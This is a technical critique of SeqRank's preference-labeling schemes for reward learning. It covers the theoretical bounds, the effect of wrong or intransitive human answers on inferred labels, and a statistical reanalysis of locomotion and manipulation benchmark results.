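The simpler of the two parts of SeqRank's analysis concerns the loss on the training labels. Hwang and colleagues treat the reward as a weighted sum of a segment's features, which turns the Bradley-Terry model into logistic regression. They argue from completeness that the labels are linearly separable, meaning some set of weights ranks every labeled pair correctly. An earlier result on logistic regression then implies that the training loss falls in proportion to 1/*U* after *U* gradient steps. Because the analysis ties *U* to the number of labels, the loss falls faster under schemes that yield more labels.

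Besides completeness, separability requires answers without mistakes and a true reward that the model can represent. A person who contradicts an earlier answer can make it impossible to fit every label, and then no number of steps will bring the loss to zero.

The proof turns averages into a guarantee by showing that, after enough sessions, the total number of labels exceeds half its expected value with high probability. This halving is why the efficiency bounds in the previous section are weak (0.696 for the chain and 1 for root comparison). For sessions of 101 segments and 99% confidence, the guarantee for root comparison holds only after about 230 sessions, or 23,000 answers.

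Halving also affects the comparison because Hwang and colleagues apply it to independent pairs, whose count is exactly *N* labels for *N* answers and needs no safety margin. With the exact count, independent pairs guarantee *N* labels per session, compared with *N* + 1 for root comparison and about 0.7*N* for the chain. The guaranteed counts therefore show almost no advantage over independent pairs. The average counts do show one, and over 100 sessions the root total will rarely stray far from its mean, so the claimed order (root, then chain, then independent pairs) is still right if one accepts that more labels should mean more steps.

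The two parts of the analysis are also in some tension. On separable labels, the loss approaches zero only as the weights grow without limit, but the generalization bound contains a constant, *D*, that limits their size.

### The bound and its rates

Let *T* be the number of iterations, each with one feedback session, and let $S_{M,T}$ be the total number of labels they produce. $R(\theta)$ is the expected loss on new pairs and $\hat R(\theta)$ is the average loss on the training labels. The theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

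$$R(\theta) \le \hat R(\theta) + \sqrt{\frac{\max_t \Delta_{M,t} + 1}{S_{M,T}}}\left(2FD + 3B\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\delta)}{2}}\right)$$

for every setting θ of the weights. Here $\Delta_{M,t}$ is the maximum degree in session *t*, and *F* and *B* are functions of *M*. The form comes from *Rademacher complexity*, a measure of how well a class of models can fit random labels. The square root in front expresses the trade-off: inferred labels raise $S_{M,T}$, which tightens the bound, but they also raise the maximum degree, which loosens it.

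Independent pairs have a maximum degree of 0. For the other two schemes, Hwang and colleagues give limits that hold with probability at least 1 − δ:

$$\text{chain: } 2 + \ln\!\left(1 + \frac{M}{\ln(1/(1-\delta))}\right), \qquad \text{root: } M(2-\delta) - 3.$$

They then hold *M* fixed, set δ to 1/*T* and let *T* grow. The total number of labels grows in proportion to *T* in every scheme, and the ln(4/δ) inside the parentheses contributes a factor of ln *T* under the square root. The root limit stays below the constant 2*M*, so root comparison and independent pairs both converge at a rate of $\sqrt{\ln T / T}$. The chain's limit grows like ln *T*, which adds a second factor of ln *T* and makes its rate $\sqrt{(\ln T)^2/T}$.

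On their project page, Hwang and colleagues summarize this as a tie between root and independent pairs, with the chain worse than both. In the paper, they call root comparison theoretically superior to the baseline because it has a better rate for the training loss, has the same rate for the generalization bound, and needs half as many segments.

### Putting numbers into the bound

Rates in *T* don't show the effect of *M*, on which nearly everything here depends. The table assumes 100 sessions of 100 answers each, so that *M* = 101 for the chain and root schemes, with δ = 1/*T* = 0.01. It uses the exact average label counts from the previous section.

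| Scheme | Labels | Limit on maximum degree | Square-root factor | Equivalent independent labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent pairs | 10,000 | 0 | 0.010 | 10,000 |
| Chain | 14,310 | 11.2 | 0.029 | 1,170 |
| Root | 19,160 | 198 | 0.102 | 96 |

The chain's factor is less than a third of the root scheme's, which reverses the published order. The logarithm in the chain's limit reaches the constant in the root limit only at about $10^{83}$ iterations, or roughly $10^{60}$ after allowing for the larger number of root labels. At 100 answers per session, SeqRank's longest simulated run, with 40,000 answers, would have 400 iterations.

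The chain's extra logarithm appears only because the limit used for its maximum degree keeps rising past what the graph allows. In any scheme, a label among *M* segments has a degree of at most 2(*M* − 2), or 198 here. With *M* fixed, the chain's maximum degree therefore stops growing, and its bound converges at the same $\sqrt{\ln T/T}$ rate as the others. Zhang and Amini reach a similar conclusion about dependence with a limited range. In their example, each house price on a street depends on a fixed number of neighboring locations, and the bound shrinks at the same rate as for independent data.

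The root limit, by contrast, is close to exact. If the best segment arrives in position *n* (second or later), the label between it and the previous root has a degree of *M* + *n* − 4, the largest in that session. The best segment is equally likely to arrive in any position, so in 100 sessions it will almost certainly arrive near the end of at least one. The maximum degree then comes close to the limit of 198.

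The chain's limit, on the other hand, is slightly too low. Suppose that seven segments in a row rise or fall without a turn, so that all their pairs receive labels. The label between the two ends of this run shares a segment with five other labels within the run at each end, plus at least one more on each side where the run meets the next segment, so its degree is at least 12. About 96% of the time, 100 sessions of this size contain such a run, but under the published limit a degree above 11.2 should occur only 1% of the time. The maximum degree is typically about 15. This assumes that an edge means a shared segment, which fits the root limit exactly. The correction lowers the chain's 1,170 equivalent labels to about 890, which leaves the order unchanged.

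Independent pairs have the tightest bound by a wide margin. Root comparison has the same rate in *T*, the number of sessions, but each of its sessions counts as about one independent label in this bound, compared with 100 for a session of independent pairs. Root comparison would therefore need about 100 times as many answers to reach the same square-root factor.

The factors *F* and *B* complicate that comparison somewhat, because Hwang and colleagues put their growth at the order of *M*². This doesn't affect how the chain compares with root comparison, since both have the same *M*, but independent pairs use 200 segments per session instead of 101. If both factors grew that fast, the bound for independent pairs would be about four times looser, making it looser than the chain's but still much tighter than root comparison's. Every entry would also be multiplied by about 10,000, leaving none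 of the bounds useful. There is no obvious reason for the factors to grow this way, since the loss on one pair depends on two segments and the weights, however many other segments the session contained. Zhang and Amini's bound for ranking with a linear model has no such factor.

Their version bounds the share of pairs that a model puts in the wrong order. With the degree limits above, the confidence term alone is 0.05 for independent pairs, 0.14 for the chain and 0.50 for root comparison. Random guessing gets half of the pairs wrong, so after 10,000 answers the root bound doesn't rule out a reward model that is no better than chance.

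### Why the bound cannot reward inferred labels

No arrangement of inferred labels could have done well on this test. A segment can appear only once in each round of the schedule, so a round contains at most *M*/2 labels. The number of labels divided by the number of rounds therefore cannot exceed *M*/2, however many labels a session has. For 100 answers, this limit is about 50 in a chain or a root series, while independent pairs get 100.

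Removing the inferred labels can improve the bound. A chain that keeps only its direct labels has a maximum degree of 2, so its 10,000 labels count as 3,333 independent ones, compared with 1,170 when the inferred labels are included. If the bound were a good guide to practice, it would be better to discard a chain's inferred labels, and better still not to use a chain.

The bound is probably not a good guide to how well the reward model generalizes. It is only an upper limit, so a loose bound doesn't show that the model generalizes badly. The bound accounts for whether two labels are dependent but not how strongly, so it has to allow for the worst case, in which dependent labels all repeat the same error. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their discussion of limitations. They expect that a tighter bound exists, because root comparison had the most accurate reward model in their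 experiments, and they note that the theory of logistic regression with dependent data is incomplete. Elsewhere, they suggest that the chain's generalization error may explain its small gains in manipulation tasks. The bound doesn't support that explanation, because at any realistic number of iterations it is tighter for the chain than for root comparison, which gained more.

By contrast, the error bounds of Pukdee and colleagues are tighter when comparisons are well connected. Sharing a segment between two questions adds an edge to the dependency graph, which counts against a scheme, but it also connects the segments being compared, which counts in its favor. SeqRank's theory includes only the first effect, but a theory would need both to determine whether sharing segments helps overall.

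### Labels from different distributions

The bound also assumes that every example comes from the same distribution, and the new schemes don't meet this condition. Zhang and Amini allow examples to depend on each other, but they need a shared distribution so that the training loss is an unbiased estimate of the loss on new data.

In a root series, the first question compares two random segments, while the fiftieth compares a random segment with the best of fifty. In a chain, the pairs with inferred labels tend to be further apart in quality than random ones. Both schemes therefore train the reward model on a different mix of pairs than random sampling would produce. This mix may be better or worse for training a policy, but we can't use the theorem to predict how well the model will do on random pairs.

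In root comparison, the earlier answers also decide which segment becomes the defender, so two labels can be dependent without sharing a segment. The safe course is to treat every pair of labels in a root session as dependent, which makes each session one independent unit. That gives 100 units for 100 sessions, close to the 96 in the table, so the practical conclusion is the same.

Sessions aren't independent of each other either. The answers from one session change the reward model, which changes the policy, which changes the segments available for the next session. The degree limits apply to each session separately, so they don't account for this. The dependence between sessions affects the independent-pairs scheme as much as the other two, so the figure of 10,000 equivalent labels is also too high.

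### Correlated comparisons in language models

Work on language models provides some evidence that correlated labels can cause problems in practice. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained on human preferences. To collect comparisons faster, the researchers asked each labeler to rank between four and nine responses to the same prompt. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 labeled pairs, and each response appears in eight of them.

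"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" reports that when all the pairs from all the prompts were shuffled into one dataset, a single pass through it made the reward model overfit. The paper explains that each response could contribute to as many as eight separate gradient updates, and that the model tended to overfit whenever it saw the same data more than once. Keeping all the pairs from one prompt together as a single element of a training batch and averaging their losses stopped the overfitting and considerably improved accuracy and loss on held-out comparisons. Training also took less compute, because the model had to process each response only once instead of once for every pair it appeared in.

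The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that all comparisons from one prompt still typically go into the same batch, where they are averaged into one grouped update. It gives a second reason for the averaging, which is that prompts with more responses would otherwise dominate the loss because they produce more pairs.

How far this applies to robots is uncertain. InstructGPT's reward model had 6 billion parameters, enough to memorize individual responses, and its training labels were noisy because the people who gave them often disagreed. SeqRank's reward model is a small network that learned mostly from an error-free teacher. In Choi and colleagues' tests with a simulated teacher, thousands of passes through the same labels improved the results.

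Root comparison is still more exposed to both problems than InstructGPT was. In a session of 101 segments, the best segment appears in 100 labels, while a response in InstructGPT appeared in at most eight. The number of labels also varies widely between sessions. Because SeqRank weights every label equally, a session with 300 labels has three times the influence of one with 100, even though a person gave the same number of answers in each. Averaging the loss within each session first, as InstructGPT did within each prompt, would remove that imbalance without discarding any labels.

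## Wrong and inconsistent answers

Unlike the simulated teacher assumed so far, people get comparisons wrong, and how often depends on what they are comparing. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, gave crowd workers paired questions with known answers. The workers chose wrongly in 6% of questions about the areas of circles, 13% about people's ages, 17% about distances between cities, 20% about the pitch of piano notes and 40% about spelling mistakes in a text. With independent pairs, a wrong answer produces only one false label. In a chain or a root series, it can also produce false inferred labels.

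### One wrong answer among ten segments

The ten segments from the earlier example have rewards of 2, 5, 1, 8, 6, 4, 3, 7, 9 and 10, in the order they were sampled. Suppose a person gets exactly one of the nine answers wrong.

| Scheme | Wrong answer | Labels | False labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | none | 26 | 0 |
| Root | 7 beats 8 | 32 | 1 |
| Root | 3 beats 8 | 37 | 5 |
| Chain | none | 15 | 0 |
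| Chain | 3 beats 4 | 16 | 1 |
| Chain | 1 beats 8 | 22 | 6 |

If the person wrongly prefers segment 7 to segment 8, 7 becomes the root and is placed above all seven earlier segments. Six of those seven labels are still true, because 7 is better than every earlier segment except 8. If the person wrongly prefers 3 to 8, 3 is also placed above 4, 5 and 6, which makes four false labels. When 7 is then added, the person correctly prefers it to 3, and it is placed above the whole tree, including 8. This adds another false label, 7≻8, even though the person never compared those two segments.

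Mistakes on near-ties create few false labels. Suppose the person wrongly prefers a segment with reward *a* to one with a higher reward *b*, and answers everything else correctly. Every false label must then depend on that answer. Such a label ranks a segment *x* with reward at least *a* above a segment *y* with reward at most *b*. It is false only if *y* has a higher reward than *x*, so both rewards must lie in the range from *a* to *b*. If no other sampled segment lies in that range, the mistake creates only one false label. A gross error has many segments in its range, so it can put many pairs in the wrong order.

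A person who follows the Bradley-Terry model mostly makes mistakes when the two rewards are close. With the rewards above, they would prefer 7 to 8 about 27% of the time but 3 to 8 only 0.7% of the time. Lapses, such as looking away or pressing the wrong key, can cause errors however large the gap is. Christiano and colleagues assume that people answer at random 10% of the time, which implies 5% wrong answers of this kind, since half of the random answers are right by luck.

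False labels also have a larger effect on the reward model than true ones. If the model already assigns the correct rewards to the ten segments, the false label 3≻8 has an effect of 0.993, measured as before by the slope of the loss. The five false labels in that series have a combined effect of 4.3, compared with 2.0 for the 32 true ones, most of which the model already fits well.

### One lapse in a hundred answers

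In a longer root series, one wrong answer can produce far more false labels. Suppose the person wrongly prefers the 51st of 101 segments to the best one so far, and makes no other mistake. The new root is roughly a random segment, so on average about half of the 50 earlier segments are better than it. The next challenger to win has beaten only this weak root, and on average a quarter of the earlier segments are better than that challenger. For the next winner, the fraction is an eighth, and so on. The expected number of false labels is about 50 × (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …), or 50.

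In a chain, the damage stays within one unbroken stretch. A label that spans *m* consecutive segments and includes the wrong answer is false only if those segments have one particular order out of *m*!. The wrong answer can sit at any of *m* − 1 links and can point either way, so the expected number of false labels in a long chain is

$$\sum_{m=2}^{\infty} \frac{2(m-1)}{m!} = 2.$$

| Scheme | Average labels from 100 answers with one lapse | False labels | Share false |
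|---|---|---|---|
| Independent pairs | 100 | 1 | 1% |
| Chain | 145 | 2 | 1.4% |
| Root | 410 | 50 | 12% |

The lapse more than doubles the number of labels in the root series, from 192 to about 410, because each change of root adds a label for every earlier segment. Feedback efficiency therefore rises as the answers get worse. In a root series of this length, a person who answers every question by tossing a coin would produce about 26 labels per answer, compared with 1.92 for a person who never errs. In a chain, coin tosses would produce about 2 labels per answer instead of 1.43. Feedback efficiency measures a scheme's yield only if the answers are sound, and a high figure from human labelers could be a sign of wrong answers.

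### Chains, stars and electrical resistance

Those counts treat every label as a separate fact. A statistician would instead ask how accurately the noisy direct answers determine each segment's quality. The usual tool is the *comparison graph*, which has a point for each segment and a line between any two segments that somebody compared. (In the dependency graph of the previous section, the points were labels.) A chain forms a *path*. If the best segment came first, root comparison would form a *star*, with that segment at the center and a line from it to each of the others.

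Shah and colleagues give each of *d* items an unknown score and ask how well *n* noisy comparisons can recover all the scores. They measure the total squared error for the least favorable set of true scores. For a star, or for a complete graph in which every pair is compared, the smallest achievable error is of order $d^2/n$. For a path it is at least of order $d^3/n$. Up to constant factors, a path of 100 items therefore needs at least 100 times as many comparisons as a star for the same accuracy. In their simulations, the star and the complete graph had the lowest errors, and the path was among the worst. They also recruited 140 crowd workers for each of three tasks (circles, ages and distances) and assigned them to five kinds of graph, which did not include the star. Of these five, the complete graph did best and the path did worst.

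A path does badly because comparing its first segment with its last requires adding up every estimated gap in between, and the small errors in those estimates accumulate.

Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, make this precise for each pair. Their bound on the error in the estimated difference between the scores of items *i* and *j*, with *M* items in total, is proportional to

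$$\sqrt{R_{ij}\log M} + \frac{(\log M)^2}{\lambda_2}$$

when the true scores lie within a limited range. $R_{ij}$ is the *effective resistance* between the two items. Imagine replacing every comparison with a one-ohm resistor and measuring the resistance between the two points. Resistors in a row add up, while parallel routes lower the total, so two items have a low resistance if many short routes connect them. $\lambda_2$ is the *spectral gap*, a number computed from the matrix of connections that describes the graph as a whole. It is zero if the graph is in separate pieces, small if a few comparisons are all that hold two large parts together, and large if every group of items has many links to the rest.

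A chain or a root tree has only one route between any two segments, so the resistance is the number of links. The resistance between the two ends of a 100-segment chain is 99. In a root tree, the successive record holders form a path, and every other segment links directly to one of them. A random ordering of 100 segments produces about 5 record holders on average, so any two segments are typically within about 6 links of each other. The inferred labels don't count as extra resistors, because the theorem requires each outcome to have independent noise.

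*ℓ∞-Bounds of the MLE in the BTL Model under General Comparison Graphs* (Li, Shrotriya and Rinaldo, 2021) contains the theorem that comes closest to comparing the two schemes directly. If people judge every linked pair in a tree *L* times, the largest error in any score is at most of order $\sqrt{D \log M / L}$, where *D* is the number of links in the tree's longest route. The longest route has 99 links in the chain and about 6 in the root tree, so the chain's bound is about four times as large.

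That advantage shrinks when segments differ widely in quality. Han and colleagues weight each link in their bound by *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability that one item beats the other. This weight is largest for an even match, because a predictable result conveys little information. A comparison between segments five points apart has as much resistance as 38 even matches in a row. Root comparison includes many uneven matches. If quality is spread evenly over a range, a random segment is on average half the range below the best one, while two neighbors in a chain are on average a third of the range apart.

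Independent pairs don't form a connected graph, so the resistance between segments from different pairs is infinite, and only shared features can put those segments on a common scale.

### How far the graph theory carries over

The theorems give every item a separate score, whereas a reward model computes scores from shared features. Hwang and colleagues encode each segment as 256 features. If the encoder were fixed, there would be 256 numbers to learn, whether people judged 100 segments or 10,000. Two segments 99 links apart in a chain might show almost the same motion, and the model would then score them alike even without the comparisons that link them. Shared features probably help independent pairs most, but they also let the model relate distant segments in a chain through fewer comparisons.

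The theorems also assume that the graph is fixed before anyone answers. This is true of a chain, but the root tree is built from the answers, so a mistaken answer changes which segments are compared next. The figure of 6 links applies to a tree built without mistakes.

The theory requires far more answers than any of the schemes collects. Han and colleagues' result requires a spectral gap well above $(\log M)^2$, which is 21 for 100 items. With one answer per pair, a star has a spectral gap of 1, the most any tree of that size can have, and a 100-segment path has about 0.001. Li and colleagues require the number of answers per pair to grow faster than *M*, which means asking each question hundreds of times for 100 segments. With one answer per question, the best-fitting scores in a tree aren't finite. Han and colleagues note that finite estimates exist only if a chain of wins leads from every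 item to every other, which requires cycles that a tree doesn't have. The scores can therefore grow without limit, as they can with an error-free teacher. The theory gives reason to expect compact graphs to do better when answers are noisy, but it doesn't predict how much better they would do in a robot experiment.

It also depends on the assumption that a score lies behind each answer. In *Worst-case vs Average-case Design for Estimation from Fixed Pairwise Comparisons*, Pananjady, Mao and colleagues (2017) drop the scores and assume only that the items have a true order and that an item's chance of winning doesn't fall as its opponent gets worse. They prove that, under these assumptions, even unlimited answers to every question in many sparse graphs can't recover the probabilities for all pairs. For example, if the better segment wins 75% of the time regardless of the gap, twenty segments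 worse than the same root would each lose 75% of their repeated comparisons with it, and their order among themselves would stay unknown. Assigning items to positions at random helps, with an error that depends on how many comparisons each item is in. That number is two for nearly every segment in a chain and one for most segments in a root tree.

### Whether human preferences are transitive

Even a careful person's answers could make the inference wrong if their preferences were intransitive, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. To support transitivity, Hwang and colleagues cite *Transitivity of preferences* (2011) by Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober. The three psychologists reconsider the data from Amos Tversky's 1969 experiment, the best-known evidence for intransitive choice, and from more than 20 other studies of people and animals. They argue that any claim of a violation needs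 evidence beyond a reasonable doubt, and conclude that many of the data sets from studies designed to provoke intransitive choices are consistent with transitive preferences.

Psychologists still disagree about whether Tversky's result replicates. *Risky decision making* reports that recent attempts to replicate his study did not reproduce the intransitive pattern. But Ranyard and Taylor, in *intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, describe a review of six replications in which many individuals predictably violated *weak stochastic transitivity*. Under this condition, someone who chooses A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, also chooses A over C at least half the time.

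Both findings can hold, because a person can violate the weak stochastic condition without having intransitive preferences, as Regenwetter and colleagues argue. Suppose someone's ranking fluctuates among A≻B≻C, B≻C≻A and C≻A≻B, each a third of the time. Every ranking is transitive, yet the person chooses A over B two-thirds of the time, and likewise B over C and C over A.

That supports the psychological principle but not the inferred labels. *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* (Birnbaum, 2011), a comment on the paper, describes its approach as assuming that a person samples a new preference from such a mixture at each choice. If our example person answers A≻B and then B≻C, SeqRank adds the label A≻C, which the person would contradict two times out of three if asked directly. SeqRank needs transitivity across *separate answers*, a stronger condition than the one Regenwetter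 and colleagues defend.

In *Transitivity Violations Undermine Rating Scales in Motivation Research*, 94 students compared pairs of motives, with the option of calling two motives equally important. About 60% of the students had no intransitive triads (sets of three motives). The average violation rate was 4%, but one student's rate was 55%. Ordinary lapses could explain the 4% average. If a person with perfectly transitive preferences and no ties answered 5% of comparisons wrong at random, 4.8% of triads would be circular.

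In robotics, *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (Shankar, Ding and Gao, 2026) takes the opposite view from SeqRank, calling human preferences frequently intransitive and dependent on context. Its example is a user of an assistive robot who prefers fast to slow and silent to talkative, but strongly dislikes a robot that is both fast and silent, because it might startle them. These preferences depend on context, but they don't form a cycle. The user could consistently rank fast and talkative first, then slow and silent, then slow and talkative, with fast and silent last. The example is therefore a problem for a reward model that adds up separate scores for speed and silence, but not for inference between whole behaviors.

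Shankar and colleagues cite Tversky's lottery experiment for their general claim but did not measure how often cycles occurred. Their study does show why few people would check, since covering every pair of robot settings required 153 comparisons and the ten participants, all adults with paralysis, completed about 41 in the 30 minutes allowed. The claim that people judge robot motion transitively and the claim that they don't both remain largely assumptions.

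### What a scheme can detect

Chains and root series cannot reveal contradictory answers, because every question after the first introduces a segment that nobody has judged before, so the answers never form a cycle. Each of the $2^{100}$ possible patterns of 100 answers is consistent with some ranking of the 101 segments. Independent pairs and knockouts cannot reveal contradictions either, nor can binary insertion, which never asks a question whose answer the list already implies. Choi and colleagues did, however, test ranked lists with artificial label noise. A reward model with shared features may fit some labels poorly when answers conflict, but a network that is too simple could equally cause a poor fit.

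Two counts can flag a careless labeler, though they can't identify which answer is wrong. The first is how often the root changes. If segments arrive in random order and the labeler answers correctly, it changes about 4 times in 100 questions. One mistake halfway through raises the average to 8, and random answers would raise it to 50. The second count applies to a chain, where the preference should change direction at about 66 of the 99 interior segments, compared with about 50 for random answers.

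Testing directly for inconsistent answers requires questions that close short cycles. After A≻B and B≻C, the program would ask about A and C instead of inferring the result. *Advancing preference testing in humans and animals* recommends reporting an "intransitivity ratio" with any ranking built from pairs, even though it describes violations as relatively scarce. For SeqRank, asking about 100 randomly chosen inferred labels would show, to within a few percentage points, how often people disagree with them. Long cycles can't replace short ones in this test. Comparing the last segment of a 100-segment chain with the first would cut the largest resistance from 99 to 25, but it would reveal a contradiction only if all 100 preferences ran the same way around the ring.

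In a root series, extra answers are most useful for rechecking upsets, where a new segment appears to beat the current root. The 51st segment has only a 1-in-51 chance of being the best so far. If 5% of answers are wrong at random, an apparent win at that point is genuine only about 28% of the time. Asking again, and changing the root only if the challenger wins twice, raises that to 88% if the second answer is a fresh judgment. This would take about nine extra answers in a series of 100. Repeating the question won't help if the person misreads the motion the same way both times.

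## Simulated-teacher experiments in locomotion and manipulation

Hwang and colleagues compared the three schemes on 11 tasks, using a simulated teacher that answered every question without error. Five are locomotion tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a collection of simulated bodies that an agent learns to move. The other six are manipulation tasks from Meta-World, a benchmark for a simulated robot arm. Root comparison had the highest average score in every task, but in most tasks the scores varied so much between runs that the result for that task alone is weak evidence that root comparison is better.

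### Tasks, learner and budgets

In the locomotion tasks, a two-legged walker, a four-legged robot and a humanoid have to walk, a two-legged cheetah has to run, and a one-legged hopper has to hop. In the manipulation tasks, a robot arm has to press a button, open a door, a drawer and a window, sweep an object into a hole, and hammer a nail into a wooden box.

Hwang and colleagues trained ten agents for each combination of task and scheme, each with a different random seed. Within a task, every scheme received the same number of answers. The main learner was Meta-Reward-Net, a nested method. *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity* (2026) describes the general form of such methods, in which an inner problem trains a policy on a fixed reward model and an outer problem adjusts the reward model to predict preferences between segments that the resulting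 policy produces. The comparison scheme changes only the labels that the outer problem uses.

Hwang and colleagues also trained agents directly on the true reward with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard off-policy algorithm, and treated their scores as the upper bound for each task.

The locomotion score is the total true reward in an episode. *Improved Sample Complexity Analysis For First Order Bilevel Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a walker walk episode lasts 1,000 steps and each step earns between 0 and 1, so a perfect score is 1,000. The other four locomotion tasks use the same scale. The manipulation score is the percentage of attempts that succeed.

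The number of answers ranged from 200 for cheetah run to 40,000 for humanoid walk. If a person took 4 seconds per answer, 200 answers would take about 13 minutes and 40,000 would take about 44 hours. Five of the six manipulation tasks used at least 10,000 answers, or 11 hours of judging, so few people would want to give the number of answers that most of these results required.

### The results

Each cell in the next two tables gives the average over ten runs, followed by the standard deviation. The first table covers locomotion.

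| Task | Answers | Root | Chain | Independent pairs | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker walk | 400 | 907.5 ± 66.2 | 883.7 ± 71.9 | 862.5 ± 85.3 | 957.3 ± 2.3 |
| Cheetah run | 200 | 739.4 ± 100.8 | 715.8 ± 117.4 | 690.2 ± 93.2 | 886.9 ± 43.2 |
| Quadruped walk | 1,000 | 728.8 ± 274.1 | 479.5 ± 234.7 | 353.5 ± 183.9 | 843.3 ± 247.3 |
| Humanoid walk | 40,000 | 163.8 ± 71.6 | 141.3 ± 34.4 | 114.3 ± 80.5 | 272.5 ± 117.0 |
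| Hopper hop | 4,000 | 100.1 ± 70.7 | 37.3 ± 59.8 | 26.2 ± 37.0 | 273.5 ± 47.0 |

The second gives success rates in manipulation, in percent.

| Task | Answers | Root | Chain | Independent pairs | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button press | 10,000 | 97.6 ± 5.6 | 97.0 ± 4.3 | 95.6 ± 7.6 | 99.3 ± 0.9 |
| Door open | 10,000 | 97.8 ± 5.0 | 77.4 ± 40.8 | 77.9 ± 41.3 | 100.0 ± 0.0 |
| Drawer open | 20,000 | 89.9 ± 31.6 | 72.0 ± 45.4 | 65.3 ± 41.6 | 99.9 ± 0.3 |
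| Sweep into | 10,000 | 88.0 ± 31.0 | 55.7 ± 48.1 | 68.4 ± 35.2 | 88.8 ± 29.9 |
| Window open | 1,000 | 70.7 ± 40.8 | 66.1 ± 36.5 | 55.9 ± 45.1 | 99.9 ± 0.3 |
| Hammer | 10,000 | 48.8 ± 41.2 | 30.8 ± 35.4 | 31.0 ± 24.7 | 91.5 ± 26.5 |

In humanoid walk and hopper hop, even the agents trained on the true reward scored only about 273 out of 1,000. The results on these two tasks therefore come from agents at an early stage of competence, and with a score of 100 in hopper hop, the agent trained with root comparison still hopped poorly.

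### Where 29% and 25% come from

Hwang and colleagues report that root comparison improves locomotion rewards by an average of 29.0% over independent pairs. This figure is the increase in the total of the five average rewards, from 2,046.7 with independent pairs to 2,639.6 with root comparison. Quadruped walk contributes 375.3 of the 592.9 gain, or 63%.

A task where the scores are low has little influence on such a total. Hopper hop nearly quadrupled its reward, from 26.2 to 100.1, but contributes only 12% of the gain. If we instead work out the percentage gain in each task and average the five, hopper hop dominates, because its gain is 282%. The result depends heavily on the method:

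| Calculation | Chain | Root |
|---|---|---|
| Summed rewards | 10.3% | 29.0% |
| Summed rewards without quadruped walk | 5.0% | 12.9% |
| Average of the five percentage gains | 21.6% | 88.8% |
| Median of the five percentage gains | 23.6% | 43.3% |

The tasks differ in difficulty and room for improvement, so none of these is the correct average. Dividing each score by that of the agents trained on the true reward is probably fairer, because each task then counts equally and a tiny baseline can't inflate the result. Measured this way, independent pairs average 52% of the true-reward score, the chain 59% and root comparison 72%.

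The manipulation figure is easier to interpret because no single task dominates it. Average success rose from 65.7% with independent pairs to 82.1% with root comparison, a gain of 16.4 percentage points, or 25.0% in relative terms. Button press, which was already close to perfect, gained 2 points, and the other five tasks gained between 15 and 25.

Root comparison also closed 50% of the gap between independent pairs and the true reward in locomotion and 53% in manipulation, while the chain closed 18% and 3%.

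### How strong the evidence is

Ten runs per scheme is a small sample when results vary this much. Welch's *t* divides the difference between two averages by its standard error, without assuming that both groups vary equally. At this sample size, a value above roughly 2.1 would occur less than 5% of the time if the schemes were equally good. The table compares root comparison with independent pairs. Gains are in reward for the first five tasks and in percentage points for the rest, and the last column shows the share of the gap to the true-reward agents that root comparison closed.

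| Task | Gain | Welch *t* | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker walk | 45.0 | 1.3 | 47% |
| Cheetah run | 49.2 | 1.1 | 25% |
| Quadruped walk | 375.3 | 3.6 | 77% |
| Humanoid walk | 49.5 | 1.5 | 31% |
| Hopper hop | 73.9 | 2.9 | 30% |
| Button press | 2.0 | 0.7 | 54% |
| Door open | 19.9 | 1.5 | 90% |
| Drawer open | 24.6 | 1.5 | 71% |
| Sweep into | 19.6 | 1.3 | 96% |
| Window open | 14.8 | 0.8 | 34% |
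| Hammer | 17.8 | 1.2 | 29% |

When each task is tested separately, only quadruped walk and hopper hop show a clear difference between schemes. Testing 11 tasks gives 11 chances of a false alarm, and a simple correction for this divides the 5% threshold by 11, to 0.0045. Only quadruped walk then passes, with a *p*-value of about 0.0025 compared with 0.011 for hopper hop. For the other nine tasks, it would take roughly 35 to 175 runs per scheme to reliably detect gains of the observed size.

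The evidence for root comparison is much stronger when the tasks are taken together, though. If the two schemes were equally good, the chance of root comparison winning all 11 tasks would be 1 in 2,048. To account for the size of the gains, we can combine the averages and their standard errors. This gives a gain in manipulation of 16.4 points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 28 points. In locomotion, the summed gain is 593, with an interval of roughly 340 to 850, or 16% to 41% of the baseline total. So root comparison very likely helped on these tasks with this learner, but the size of the benefit is uncertain, and for most individual tasks we can't tell whether there was one.

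The evidence for the chain is weaker. It averaged higher than independent pairs in all five locomotion tasks, but the summed gain of 211 is only 1.8 times its standard error, and 60% of it comes from quadruped walk. In manipulation, the chain did worse than independent pairs in three of the six tasks, by half a point or less in door open and hammer and by 12.7 points in sweep into. Its average gain in manipulation was 0.8 points with a standard error of 6.7, so the data are compatible with a moderate benefit or a moderate loss.

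Root comparison also had a higher average than the chain in all 11 tasks. The combined differences were 2.9 standard errors in locomotion and 2.5 in manipulation. Of the two new schemes, only root comparison has a convincing advantage over the old one.

### Failed runs in manipulation

Some of the standard deviations in manipulation are close enough to their maximum to infer roughly how individual runs went. In door open, the ten agents trained with independent pairs have an average success rate of 77.9%, with a standard deviation of 41.3. Ten numbers between 0 and 100 with that average can't have a standard deviation above 41.6, so about eight agents must have succeeded almost every time and two almost never.

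In drawer open, root comparison's average of 89.9 with a standard deviation of 31.6 likewise means that nine agents were nearly perfect and one failed completely. The chain's 72.0 ± 45.4 implies that seven agents were nearly perfect, two failed completely and one succeeded about 20% of the time.

Much of the gain in manipulation therefore comes from having fewer failed runs. This matters to someone who can train only one agent, but ten runs per scheme are too few to estimate the failure rate well. In door open, independent pairs had about two failures and root comparison had none, but if two failures were spread at random among 20 runs, both would land in the same group of ten 47% of the time.

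Training often fails for reasons unrelated to the comparison scheme. In quadruped walk, the agents trained on the true reward averaged 843.3 with a standard deviation of 247.3. Since no run can score above 1,000, at least one of the ten runs must have scored below 500. Some of the variation in the other columns probably comes from the same instability in policy learning.

### Whether root comparison is more stable

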